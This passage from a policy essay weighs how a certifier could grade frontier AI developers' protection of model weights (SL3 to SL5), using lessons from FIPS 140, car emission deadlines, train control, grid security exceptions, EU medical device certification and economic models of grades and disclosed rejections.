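The American approach is workable for suppliers. NIAP reports 81 product evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year and 52 profiles. But suppliers help to write the profiles, and if a profile requires only what they can already achieve, a high pass rate is weak evidence that the products would withstand a serious attack. Because products must conform exactly to the profile, suppliers also get no credit for doing more than it requires.

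### FIPS 140: levels and dates

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. It has four levels:

- Level 1 requires approved encryption methods but no special physical protection.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering.
- Level 3 requires the module to resist intruders and to erase its keys if someone opens it.
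- Level 4 requires it to detect physical attacks from any side and to cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

A low FIPS 140 level needn't be a poor result, because the levels work best when a buyer picks one to suit where the module will be used. Level 1 may be enough for software on a server in a guarded room, while a device in a public place needs Level 3 or 4.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the programme with Canada, also gives each certificate a status. A module is normally "active" for five years, during which agencies may buy it for any purpose, and then becomes "historical". *FIPS 140-3*, by Keyfactor, which sells cryptographic products, quotes the rule that agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases, although they may go on using them in existing systems. A module can become historical early if experts lose confidence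 in one of its methods. In July 2022 NIST made modules historical for this reason if they relied on several older ways of agreeing on keys.

NIST has used the historical list to replace a whole standard. It began accepting modules for a new edition, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. All remaining certificates under the previous edition became historical on 21 September 2026, according to Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*. Encryption Consulting notes that the date applied to modules at every level. A Level 3 module under the old edition could therefore no longer be included in new purchases, even though a Level 1 module under the new edition could. Agencies could keep using equipment that worked, without NIST having to treat the old modules as meeting the new rules.

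A queue for reviews made the change harder on suppliers. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page reported a "significant backlog" in September 2020. One Intel module joined NIST's *Modules In Process List* in June 2025, waited 250 days for a review to start and took at least 341 days in all, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. At the end of November 2026, NIST was still telling suppliers on that list that it would assign reports "as resources become available".

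During the backlog, NIST also issued interim validations, which involved a shorter review and expired sooner than the usual five years. They expired early because the reviewers had checked less, whereas CMMC's conditional status covers known failures. If a certifier of AI developers was short of qualified assessors, it could do the same at the lower security levels. This would be a bad idea at SL4 or SL5, where a shallow review could easily miss the weakness that a state would use.

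### Would buyers read SL3 as "secure"?

Customers of an AI company would probably misread a security level too, unless the certificate explained what it meant. A level of 3 out of 5 sounds respectable, and few customers would know that RAND's scale covers targeted operations by capable states only at levels 4 and 5. Defence buyers misread EALs even with experts nearby, and most people who saw "SL3 certified" on a developer's website would have no expert to ask.

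RAND's levels are much easier to explain than EALs, though, because each one is defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. Beside the grade, a certifier could print, for example, that the developer should withstand criminal groups but not a state that has decided to steal its weights. It could also make developers repeat that statement wherever they advertise the grade. The certifier should require the assessment to cover every system that holds a usable copy of the weights, or developers could choose narrow targets for assessment, as software suppliers did.

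Developers might also stop at SL3. Suppliers in the older schemes mostly stopped at the level governments required, and the lowest federal tier that Mitch and colleagues sketch would accept SL3 or less. A business that uses an AI model gains little from SL4, because most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. A developer that reached SL4 first could end up like Honeywell, with an excellent rating and few customers willing to pay for it.

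The comparison is imperfect because governments have a more direct interest in keeping frontier models from rival states than they had in secrecy labels on office computers, and there are few enough developers that governments could put pressure on each one. But a grade won't create that pressure by itself. Suppliers responded to "C2 by '92" and the British minimum because agencies had to buy products at those levels. For SL4 to work the same way, governments would have to require it for the most dangerous models from a stated date, and then resist granting waivers like those that undercut A1.

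A pass-or-fail profile would suit frontier developers less well than it suits firewalls. A profile that required only what developers could achieve in 2026 would end up near SL3. Every developer might soon pass, and the public would see their certificates but no sign that all of them had missed a higher level. NIAP's experience is a strong reason not to let suppliers choose what the grade covers, but a much weaker reason not to show the higher levels that no one has reached.

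The certifier would also need an entry for developers that fall short of SL3, as OpenAI and Anthropic may. It could follow the Orange Book's class D and list them as "assessed, SL3 not reached". If the developers consented to publication, this entry would distinguish a company that was assessed and failed from one that never applied. The certifier could also adopt NIST's historical status. If AI tools made small groups of attackers much stronger, it could mark every older SL3 certificate as historical on a single date, so that customers would know those certificates were based on an outdated threat.

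## Four industries that missed a mandatory standard together

Computer makers could stop at C2 because nobody obliged them to reach the higher classes of the Orange Book. But legislatures and regulators sometimes order every company in an industry to meet a standard. Car makers, railroads, electricity companies and medical device makers have all received such orders, and many could not comply. The authorities gave relief each time, but on very different terms.

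### Car exhausts: a standard beyond the technology

In December 1970 the US Congress ordered car makers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from their 1975 models to 90 per cent below 1970 levels. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes this strategy as setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Congress had reason to be impatient, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers for allegedly conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls.

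The law had an escape hatch. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standard for one year if four conditions held:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest.
- The companies had made "all good faith efforts" to comply.
- The applicant had established that the technology wasn't available in time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated otherwise.

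Five companies applied in the spring of 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all on thin evidence. Judge Leventhal pointed out in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that only one of about 500 test cars had met the standard, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply.

The EPA had forecast a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor." For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, within the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's would give 0.75, almost twice the limit.

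The forecast for General Motors (GM) was even less reliable. GM had hardly tested the type of catalytic converter that the EPA thought best, so the agency combined figures for a GM car's untreated exhaust with results from converters tested mostly on Fords.

### Who has to prove that a standard is feasible

The four American applicants sued, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. Leventhal divided the burden of proof. The companies had to present evidence first, because they held the data on their own cars, and their failed tests were enough. The EPA then had to show that its forecast was reliable, because it had devised the method. The companies needed to show only that the technology was more likely than not unavailable.

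Leventhal chose this standard of proof by comparing the consequences of two mistakes. The EPA might suspend the rule and learn later that the companies could have met it, or it might refuse and find in 1975 that they couldn't. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing was safer because the agency could relax the rule afterwards.

The court thought that relaxing the standard late would do serious harm. About one American job in seven depended on the car industry, so nobody would shut it down, and the government would probably lower the standard to whatever the slowest of the three big companies could meet. Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would already have tooled up for cars that cost more and drove worse, and would then have had to sell them against rivals' cars that lacked the same equipment.

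A year's delay, by contrast, would do modest environmental damage. The 1974 models already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. A strict rule could even increase pollution if buyers disliked the new models and kept their old, dirtier cars.

Leventhal also argued that a limited "safety valve" makes it easier to enforce a strict rule. He stressed that one suspension did not justify another, and suggested that the EPA could set interim standards. The chief judge, David Bazelon, agreed with the result but didn't think judges should assess the statistics of engine tests. He would have required the EPA to let the companies and other interested parties challenge its method before it decided.

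This division of the burden of proof would work well for model weight security. A developer that says it can't reach SL4 has the network plans, supplier quotes and test results, so it should have to produce them. A certifier or regulator that still thinks SL4 is feasible should then have to explain how.

Applying Leventhal's comparison of mistakes to weights might, however, justify demanding stronger proof from the developer. An extra year of somewhat dirtier exhaust does limited harm, but an extra year without defences against states could lead to an irreversible theft. His worry about the leader is still relevant, because a developer that cut staff access to its weights would work more slowly than competitors that hadn't.

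### Interim limits and a trial in California

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973 and granted the suspension on 11 April. By then the technology had improved a good deal. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his estimates of how much of each company's sales could meet the original standard: at least 93 per cent for GM, 55 per cent for Ford, 26 per cent each for American Motors and International Harvester, and none for Chrysler. The total was about 66 per cent, which he considered too little to satisfy demand for new cars.

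Ruckelshaus worried even more about production. At least ten million cars would need converters, and neither the car industry nor its suppliers had mass-produced them. He said he might have discounted such warnings from the car makers, who wanted the delay. But two suppliers of converters or their parts gave similar warnings, although they would lose sales from a delay. A certifier could use the same test when developers say that secure hardware can't arrive in time. The claim is more credible from a chip maker that would profit from selling the hardware than from a developer that would have to pay for it.

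The decision set one interim limit for the country and a stricter one for California.

| Standard, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| National limit for 1974 cars | 3.0 | 28 |
| National interim limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| California interim limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Most models could meet the national interim limit without a converter, but Ruckelshaus expected every new passenger car in California to need one. California accounted for about a tenth of US sales, so each company would have to learn to make converters but would not have to risk its whole output on them. A single national limit would have spread the work unevenly. The companies with the dirtiest engines might have needed converters on nearly all their cars, and those with the cleanest on hardly any.

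A weakness of industry-wide relief is that it also helps the company that has tried least. Chrysler was spending about a third as much on emission control, per dollar of sales, as Ford and GM. Ruckelshaus said he was "seriously troubled" by this, but the interim limits applied to Chrysler's cars on the same terms as everyone else's. White wrote in *The auto pollution muddle* (1973) that all parties promptly condemned the compromise.

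It did get converters onto the road. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, GM fitted them to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75 per cent, Ford to 70 per cent and American Motors to a third. A 1975 entry in the Congressional Record gives 85 per cent for GM and notes that the company had called converters out of the question two years earlier. Self-interest explains part of the industry's progress, because GM had since found that a converter let it tune engines for better fuel economy, which more than paid for the device.

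The original limits took much longer. Dexter describes further delays in 1974, 1975 and 1977. The hydrocarbon limit finally applied to 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit followed in the early 1980s. Congress had also ordered a cut in nitrogen oxides to 0.4 grams per mile for 1976 cars, but in 1977 it relaxed the limit to 1.0 gram, starting in 1981.

Smaller companies had meanwhile shown that the targets were achievable. The EPA certified in late 1972 that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. In 1976, while the US industry was calling all three of the original limits impossible, a Volvo with a more advanced "three-way" converter passed them in California's tests. This did not prove that the whole industry could have complied on time, and Ruckelshaus thought that switching other manufacturers to Honda's design would take well over five years.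 Similarly, a small AI laboratory that reached SL4 would prove that the defences worked, but a company with data centres on several continents might still need years to install them.

### Train control: more time for railroads that had installed the equipment

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded within weeks by requiring positive train control (PTC), a system that automatically slows or stops a train when its crew isn't operating it safely. The railroads had until the end of 2015 to install it on main lines that carried passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. The AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* counts 41 railroads under the law, including the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak and 28 commuter lines.

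The basic technology existed, but nobody had built it on this scale. Locomotives needed computers and radios, the tracks needed transmitters, and each railroad's trains had to work with the equipment of every other railroad whose tracks they used. Only a few suppliers served the whole industry. In 2013 the federal communications regulator halted work on thousands of radio masts for about a year while it decided how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites.

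By autumn 2015, almost every railroad was going to miss the deadline. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and the most dangerous chemicals in January, because running those trains without PTC would be illegal. Congress extended the deadline in October because it couldn't threaten a shutdown that would hurt the public more than the railroads. Leventhal had made the same point about the car industry.

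The new law was more demanding than a simple change of date. The Department of Transportation explains that the railroads now had until the end of 2018, and could get up to two more years only for "non-hardware, operational aspects" of the work. To qualify, a railroad had to have:

- installed all its PTC equipment and acquired the radio spectrum it needed;
- trained the employees whom the rules required it to train;
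- begun running the system, on most of its required territory in the case of the big freight companies and Amtrak;
- committed itself to a schedule for the rest.

The department had to approve the extension if a railroad met the criteria. This protected railroads from officials changing the terms later and left officials little room to do favours. Each railroad also had to set yearly targets in a revised plan and could be fined for missing them.

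Only four railroads finished everything by the end of 2018, and the others asked for more time. The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, published each railroad's progress every quarter, based on the companies' own reports. Its figures show how the remaining work shrank:

- In June 2019 PTC was operating on about 50,300 of nearly 58,000 required miles, or 87 per cent, as the Federal Railroad Administration (2019) told a Senate committee.
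- At the end of 2019 the share was 96.3 per cent, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020).
- By 30 September 2020 only about 223 miles were left, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported.
- On 29 December 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles.

The percentages slightly overstated the railroads' progress, because some of the hardest work came last. GAO (2020) found that several companies faced tight schedules for testing and for making their systems work together, and that software and supplier problems made this worse. But by the time the regulator announced completion, it had certified that each system met the technical requirements, so the result didn't rest on self-reporting alone.

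The delay also led to deaths. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a 30-mile-an-hour bend near DuPont, Washington, at about 80 miles an hour and derailed, killing three people. The line had no working PTC, though the original law required it to be running two years earlier. Federal investigators concluded that PTC would have prevented the derailment.

The distinction between hardware and operation would be useful for SL4. A developer could get a limited extension to test its restrictions on outgoing data if the equipment was already in place. A developer that had bought nothing would not qualify, however detailed its plan.

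### The power grid: exceptions that rarely expire

Power companies run control equipment that can last for decades, and some of it was built before anyone expected an attack over a network. An old device may be unable to lock out a user who keeps entering the wrong password. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes cybersecurity standards for the US grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. When FERC approved the first mandatory set in 2008, it created the "technical feasibility exception" to avoid forcing companies to scrap working equipment.

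A company that wants an exception applies to one of six regional bodies. FERC's 2008 order required a senior manager's approval, a justification, substitute safeguards and a plan for eventually meeting the requirement. The substitutes must achieve "at least a comparable level of security". Once an exception is approved, auditors check the company against the substitutes instead of the original requirement. A grid exception therefore changes what the company has to do, while a CMMC waiver removes only the assessment.

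NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) counts 329 exceptions in force in June 2024, covering 11,051 pieces of equipment and systems. They belonged to 94 companies, about a third of the 270 that reported having the more important kinds of grid system. Two password rules accounted for 208 of the exceptions. One requires a company to limit failed log-ins or raise an alarm after too many, and the other requires regular password changes.

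Companies seldom cited cost as their reason for not complying. They gave "not technically possible" as the reason for 294 exceptions, "operationally infeasible" for 29, excessive cost for three, safety for two and a conflict with another law for one. These labels may understate the role of money, because a company that could comply by buying a newer relay might still describe compliance as technically impossible with its old one.

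The substitute safeguards included locked rooms, isolated networks, tighter firewalls and closer monitoring. But NERC says companies provided most of them by complying with other standards in the same set. A company that already had to isolate a device adds no protection by listing the isolation as a substitute. NERC's task force still judged that the exceptions had not harmed the grid's reliability and that security was comparable to what full compliance would have provided. The task force consists of NERC and the regional bodies that approve the exceptions, so its members were partly judging their own work.

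The refusals also raise doubts about how strictly reviewers tested the substitute safeguards. The regional bodies disapproved seven applications in the year. Three had inaccurate equipment counts, two didn't need an exception, one had gone to the wrong region, and one was refused by accident. None was refused because its substitute safeguards were too weak. Reviewers may have resolved such weaknesses before the formal decision, but the published figures don't show this.

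Hardly any of the 329 exceptions had an end date. NERC reports four due to expire in its text but two in its chart. FERC had asked for a timeline for ending each exception unless the company could justify not having one, so the justification seems to have become routine. Companies gave up 44 exceptions during the year, mostly because they had replaced the old equipment in the normal course of business, but they gained others and the total did not change.

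NERC then proposed to drop the approval process, partly because of the paperwork. Under its revised standards, a company that finds its system can't meet certain rules would choose an equally effective substitute itself and document the decision for auditors. The new exception, worded "per system capability", also applies to six requirements that had none before. FERC approved the standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) but objected that the change would remove transparency and meaningful oversight. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report each use of the exception and send FERC anonymous totals every year, but it did not require approval in advance. The change takes effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

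An open-ended exception is defensible for an old device that does one job in a locked substation, because the company will replace it with a better one when it wears out. Frontier developers have less need for an open-ended exception because they replace their chips every few years. A certifier could limit an exception to the life of a particular machine and not extend it to the next purchase. Otherwise a developer could keep ordering hardware without the missing feature and report each time that compliance was impossible.

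### Medical devices: a queue for the certifiers

The European Union tightened its rules on medical devices in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Under the new Medical Device Regulation, makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a national authority. The certifiers also had to requalify, and only about 20 had done so when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

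Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on the market until May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022, certifiers had received roughly 8,000 applications under the new regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates. Assessments commonly took more than a year. Hospitals risked losing products that nobody had found unsafe, including some with no ready substitute.

The shortage of certifiers wasn't the only cause. Some manufacturers had put off applying, and some applications were incomplete. The EU's response, Regulation 2023/607, extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most implants and other high-risk devices, and to the end of 2028 for the rest. The manufacturer had to satisfy several conditions:

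- It had a quality management system under the new rules, and had formally applied to a certifier, by 26 May 2024.
- It had a signed agreement with the certifier by 26 September 2024.
- The device still met the old rules and posed no unacceptable risk.
- The manufacturer made no significant change to its design or purpose.

The first two conditions separate manufacturers waiting on a certifier from those that never applied. A manufacturer can't control how fast a certifier works, but it can apply on time. The extension also prolonged certificates under the old rules, without treating the devices as having passed the new ones.

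Both dates for joining the queue have passed, but the result is still unknown because the final deadlines under the 2023 regulation are yet to come. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider reform to make certification less burdensome, partly by ending the fixed five-year life of certificates. Manufacturers could reasonably take this as a sign that the rules may be relaxed again.

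If frontier developers ever failed to meet the standard only because qualified assessors were scarce, a certifier could borrow the rule about applying by a set date, but not the ban on significant changes. For a hip implant, that ban keeps a known product on the market, but it would stop an AI developer from fixing network vulnerabilities that attackers discover while it waits to be assessed.

### What went with compliance

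| Case | Why companies failed | Relief | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car emissions | Converters were unproven, and nobody had mass-produced them | One year from 1973, then more delays | Interim limits, with converters in California | Converters on most 1975 cars; the original hydrocarbon limit five years late |
| Train control | A huge shared system with few suppliers | Three years, and up to two more | Hardware, spectrum and training by the end of 2018; yearly targets; public progress reports | Complete in December 2020, five years late |
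| Grid cybersecurity | Old equipment couldn't do what the rules required | Exceptions for particular equipment, nearly all without an end date | Substitute safeguards, subject to audit | 329 exceptions in June 2024, as many as a year earlier |
| EU medical devices | Too few certifiers, and late applications | To the end of 2027 or 2028 | Application and contract by set dates in 2024; no major design changes | Unknown |

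The car makers and railroads eventually did most of what the law required. Both had to make costly physical changes before the final deadline. A car maker couldn't sell 1975 models in California without meeting limits far below those for 1974, and a railroad couldn't get the final two-year extension without installing the equipment. By the final stage, they had spent most of the money and had less to gain from lobbying for another delay.

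Grid companies had to provide substitute measures but seldom had to move towards meeting the original rule. The number of exceptions stayed level, and most of those that ended did so when old equipment wore out. This fits the idea that interim requirements and end dates matter, though many of the grid devices were minor and replacing them slowly may have been sensible.

In the two successful cases, outsiders could also check claims. Converter suppliers and Honda contradicted the car makers' gloomier forecasts, and anyone could see which railroads were behind. NERC, by contrast, publishes totals that don't name the companies with exceptions. FERC gets a picture of the whole industry from them, but a customer can't tell whether its own supplier is improving.

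Whether the final deadline held seems to have depended more on how much work remained than on the penalties for missing it. Congress postponed the deadline in 2015, when nearly all the railroads were far from ready and threatened to stop trains. It kept the deadline in 2020, when 223 miles remained in September. Getting most of the work done earlier may therefore make a final deadline more believable than announcing a harsher fine would.

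These cases don't prove that the conditions caused the compliance. The authorities imposed several conditions at once, so nobody can tell whether public reports would have worked without the hardware deadline. Fuel savings also helped converters, and the railroads had already invested billions in PTC by the time Congress extended the deadline. All four are well-documented cases in which the authorities gave relief and kept the standard in some form, so a fair test would also include industries that complied after being refused any relief, and others whose standard the government quietly abandoned. The four cases include two late successes, one stalemate and one unfinished case, and a different choice of industries could support another conclusion.

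The two successes also had a fixed target. A car that passed the emissions test in 1975 faced the same exhaust chemistry in 1980. But state attackers adapt to defences, so a developer that spent five years installing a fixed list of SL4 defences might still be vulnerable at the end. Under any remediation plan for model weights, the certifier would need to reassess the attackers at each milestone and have the power to add requirements as well as postpone them.

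## Economic models of grades and of disclosed rejections

Car makers and railroads couldn't choose whether a regulator would judge them, but a developer can decline to apply to a voluntary scheme. Before it decides, it will consider what the certifier might publish. Economists have studied such choices since about 1980 with simplified mathematical models of sellers, buyers and certifiers. These models show which conclusions depend on which assumptions, but they can't show how real developers will behave. Several of the usual assumptions are wrong for frontier developers.

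### Why silence can count as failure

Suppose five companies have each had an honest private audit, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know the five scores but not which company got which. If every company keeps its report private, customers treat each one as a 3, the average. The company that scored 5 therefore does better by publishing. The four silent companies now average 2.5, so the company that scored 4 publishes too, and the companies that scored 3 and then 2 follow for the same reason. Customers can then work out that the last company scored 1, even if it stays silent.

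Economists call this process unravelling. The classic versions are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Asseyer and Weksler also credit earlier papers by Viscusi and by Grossman and Hart. In Milgrom's version, a salesman on commission may hide any of several pieces of data about his product, but he can't lie. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything hidden is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

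The result holds if disclosure costs nothing, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and nobody can misreport. A security audit takes money and staff time, and even a modest cost stops the unravelling early. If publishing cost 0.75 points in the example, the company with a 2 would stay silent, because it would gain only 0.5 by separating itself from the company with a 1. Customers also can't easily tell when a developer is hiding a result, because certifiers under ISO rules don't ordinarily name refused applicants.

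Unravelling also requires a developer with good news to disclose. If a scheme offers only SL5 certificates and no developer can earn one, customers have no reason to think worse of one silent developer than of another.

### What a certifier reveals when it wants fees

A certifier funded by fees has a financial interest in what it publishes. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier dealing with sellers who know their own quality and buyers who don't. Lizzeri found that, under certain conditions, the certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

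A certifier can charge a high fee for a certificate that tells buyers hardly anything. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay $1 per point of expected quality, and the certifier passes everyone except the very worst. Buyers will then pay about $50, the average, for a certified product and almost nothing for an uncertified one. Nearly every seller will therefore pay a fee of almost $50 to avoid being taken for the worst.

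By this reasoning, a commercial certifier would want a weight-security standard that almost every developer could pass, which is the opposite of SL5. Letting the certifier set the pass mark would therefore be unwise. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but this isn't guaranteed. Under Common Criteria, suppliers shopped around for cheaper evaluations.

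Quality is fixed in that model. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose it. They found that a certifier gives the seller more reason to improve quality, but that quality is still lower than it would be if buyers could see it for themselves.

### How less detail can draw in more applicants

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) showed that a non-profit certifier that cares only about informing the public should use broad grades rather than exact scores if companies can choose not to apply and applying costs them something. A company in the middle doesn't want the certifier to announce that it is mediocre, but it may apply if the certificate puts it in the same group as better companies.

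In their simplest case, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for a high cost of applying, equal to 40 points of quality. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a company's true quality and the public's estimate.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 29 points |
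| Exact scores | Companies above 80 | 21 points |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50 | Companies above 50 | 14 points |
| A pass from 40 to 80, exact scores above 80 | Companies above 40 | 10 points |

If the certifier publishes exact scores, a company with a quality of 60 gets 60 minus the cost of 40, which leaves 20. It does better by staying away, which brings 40 because the public assumes it is average among companies below 80. If the certifier instead sets a pass mark of 50, a pass raises the public's estimate to 75, which leaves the company 35 after the cost. Staying away would bring only 25, so the company applies.

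If applying costs less than about 31 points, the public learns more from exact scores than from a simple pass mark. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that, whenever applying costs anything, some coarser scheme informs the public better than exact scores do. The best scheme is either pass-or-fail or the mixture in the last row, which they call "honors" grading.

But the pass mark has to be within reach. With a pass mark of 101, nobody would apply and the typical error would stay at 29 points. The argument for coarse grades therefore supports publishing "SL3" without the detailed score behind it, but it doesn't support offering only an SL5 certificate that no developer can get.

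Real labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance passed, while its mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use. But five mandatory labels are a small sample, and governments may choose to regulate qualities that are easy to measure.

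An earlier draft, *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2014), models quality as one overall score and warns that the model is unsuitable where a single failure is enough to fail the whole product, as in tests for hazardous chemicals. Security levels for model weights work in much the same way, so the proof doesn't carry over to them, although a developer with a mediocre result would presumably still dislike having the details published.

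The same draft gives a reason to have several grades when the public expects different things of different companies. The LEED scheme for green buildings, for example, awards Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. A builder with a poor reputation may find Silver well worth applying for, while one with a fine reputation may not bother. Similarly, a little-known AI developer might want an SL3 certificate that a famous one would ignore.

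### Secret rejections and second attempts

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that companies know their own quality, so those that would fail don't apply. A developer may be less sure, because it can't know whether the assessors' hired attackers will get in. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who are as uncertain about quality as the buyers are. Its running example is academic publishing, where an author submits a paper to a top journal and, if it is rejected, quietly sends it to a less demanding one.

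The model has strict certifiers, which pass only high-quality products, and lenient ones, which also pass mediocre products. Suppose half the products are worth $100 and half are worth $40, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. Suppose also that applying a second time causes a delay that costs the seller 10 per cent of the price.

- If every seller went straight to a lenient certifier, buyers would pay $70, the average.
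- One seller could then do better by secretly trying a strict certifier. It would have an even chance of $100 or, after a rejection and a delay, $63. That averages $81.50.
- Every seller can make the same calculation. Once they all act on it, buyers realise that any product with a lenient certificate has failed elsewhere, and pay only $40 for it. Sellers then have an even chance of $100 or $36, an average of $68.

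The sellers have made themselves $2 poorer, but none of them gains by stopping alone. Now suppose a law makes certifiers publish rejections. A seller that tries the strict certifier still averages $68, because buyers will know if it failed. A seller that goes straight to a lenient certifier gets $70, so all the sellers do that.

Farhi and colleagues conclude that compulsory publication of rejections never hurts sellers as a group and sometimes helps them, although each seller on its own would avoid a certifier that published them. Buyers can end up knowing less, as in the example, where the $100 and $40 products now carry the same certificate. In a version of the model where sellers invest in quality, publication can also lower quality, because sellers who never try for the strict certificate have less reason to invest.

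For AI developers, this suggests that publishing failed attempts at SL4 might lead everyone to apply only for SL3. A certifier could avoid the problem by assessing each developer once and publishing the level it reached. A developer that tried for SL4 and missed would then be listed as SL3, with no record of a rejection. Farhi and colleagues found that this kind of grading displaces pass-or-fail certificates when the finer grading is cheap, sellers are in a hurry, and sellers don't lose by letting buyers know more.

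### When published rejection deters applicants

Consider a developer deciding whether to apply for a certificate. Let *p* be its chance of passing, *V* the value of the certificate, *H* the harm from a published refusal, and *C* the cost of the assessment. It should apply if

*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the certificate is worth $10 million to a developer, a published refusal would do it $8 million of harm, and the assessment costs $2 million. If refusals stayed private, a developer with an even chance of passing would expect to gain $5 million before paying for the assessment, so it would apply. If refusals were published, the same developer would expect only $1 million, less than the assessment costs, and would stay away. A developer with a 90 per cent chance would apply either way. Publication therefore deters the developers least sure of passing, whose weaknesses an assessor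 might most usefully find.

At SL5 the chance of passing is close to zero, so the certificate won't attract developers even if the certifier keeps refusals private. A developer might still want a private assessment to learn where its defences are weak, and the certifier could lose that business by publishing refusals.

Where some developers can pass, unravelling makes published refusals less of a deterrent to applying. If three of five developers held SL3 certificates, customers would already suspect the other two, and a published refusal would do them little extra harm. If nobody held a certificate, not applying would do a developer no harm, and the first to apply and fail would stand out. Publishing refusals is therefore riskiest when a voluntary scheme is new and has not certified anyone.

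### When publishing results does harm

A published rejection may cost a seller money, but it doesn't usually make the product worse. Publishing a bank's bad test results, however, can itself damage the bank. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013, revised 2018) studies a regulator that has tested how well banks would survive a crisis and must decide what to publish.

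In the model, a bank suffers a loss, perhaps because depositors panic, if its cash falls below a critical amount, say $1 billion. The bank owns an asset of uncertain value and can protect itself by selling the asset to investors for its expected value. At first, only the regulator knows the test results.

Suppose five banks have assets with expected values of $1.3, $1.2, $1.1, $0.9 and $0.7 billion. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors will pay the average of $1.04 billion for any bank's assets, and all five banks are safe. If it publishes every result, investors will offer the two weakest banks only $0.9 and $0.7 billion, and those banks lose their protection. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, in which information can destroy insurance that was possible only while nobody knew who would need it.

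In bad times, publishing nothing no longer works. If the values are $1.2, $1.1, $0.9, $0.8 and $0.5 billion, the average is $0.9 billion and no bank can protect itself. The regulator can help by naming only the weakest bank, since the other four then average exactly $1 billion. Goldstein and Leitner conclude that the regulator needn't publish anything when the average is high enough, and should publish only part of what it knows when the average is too low. If banks know their own results, the strong ones refuse to sell for too little, and the regulator generally has to reveal more.

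Model weights have no equivalent of this insurance, because a weak developer can't protect its weights by sharing an average grade with a strong one. The main argument for hiding bank results therefore doesn't apply. Goldstein and Leitner add that if a bank's failure would hurt the rest of society, the regulator has more reason to give it a good score. For weights, the potential harm to others is a reason to grade accurately, since a good score wouldn't stop a thief and an accurate warning would better serve the people a theft would hurt.

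But state attackers and criminals can read a public register too, and the models don't include readers who use the results to choose a victim. Suppose a criminal group can mount only one operation, which would succeed against an SL2 developer and fail against an SL3 one. If two developers in five are at SL2 and the group picks at random, it has a 40 per cent chance of success. With a published list of grades, it can pick an SL2 developer and be certain of success. The list helps the group less if it can find the weakest developer anyway. A state that can defeat SL3 has little need for the list and will probably target the developer with the best model. The case for delaying publication is therefore stronger for an SL2 grade than for an SL3 grade.

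Goldstein and Leitner also assume that the regulator follows its announced rule, even though it could later gain by giving a weak bank a high score. A certifier whose applicants have all failed faces a similar temptation to pass one of them. Once relying parties suspect it has done so, they have little reason to trust its other certificates.

### How much a universal failure tells the public

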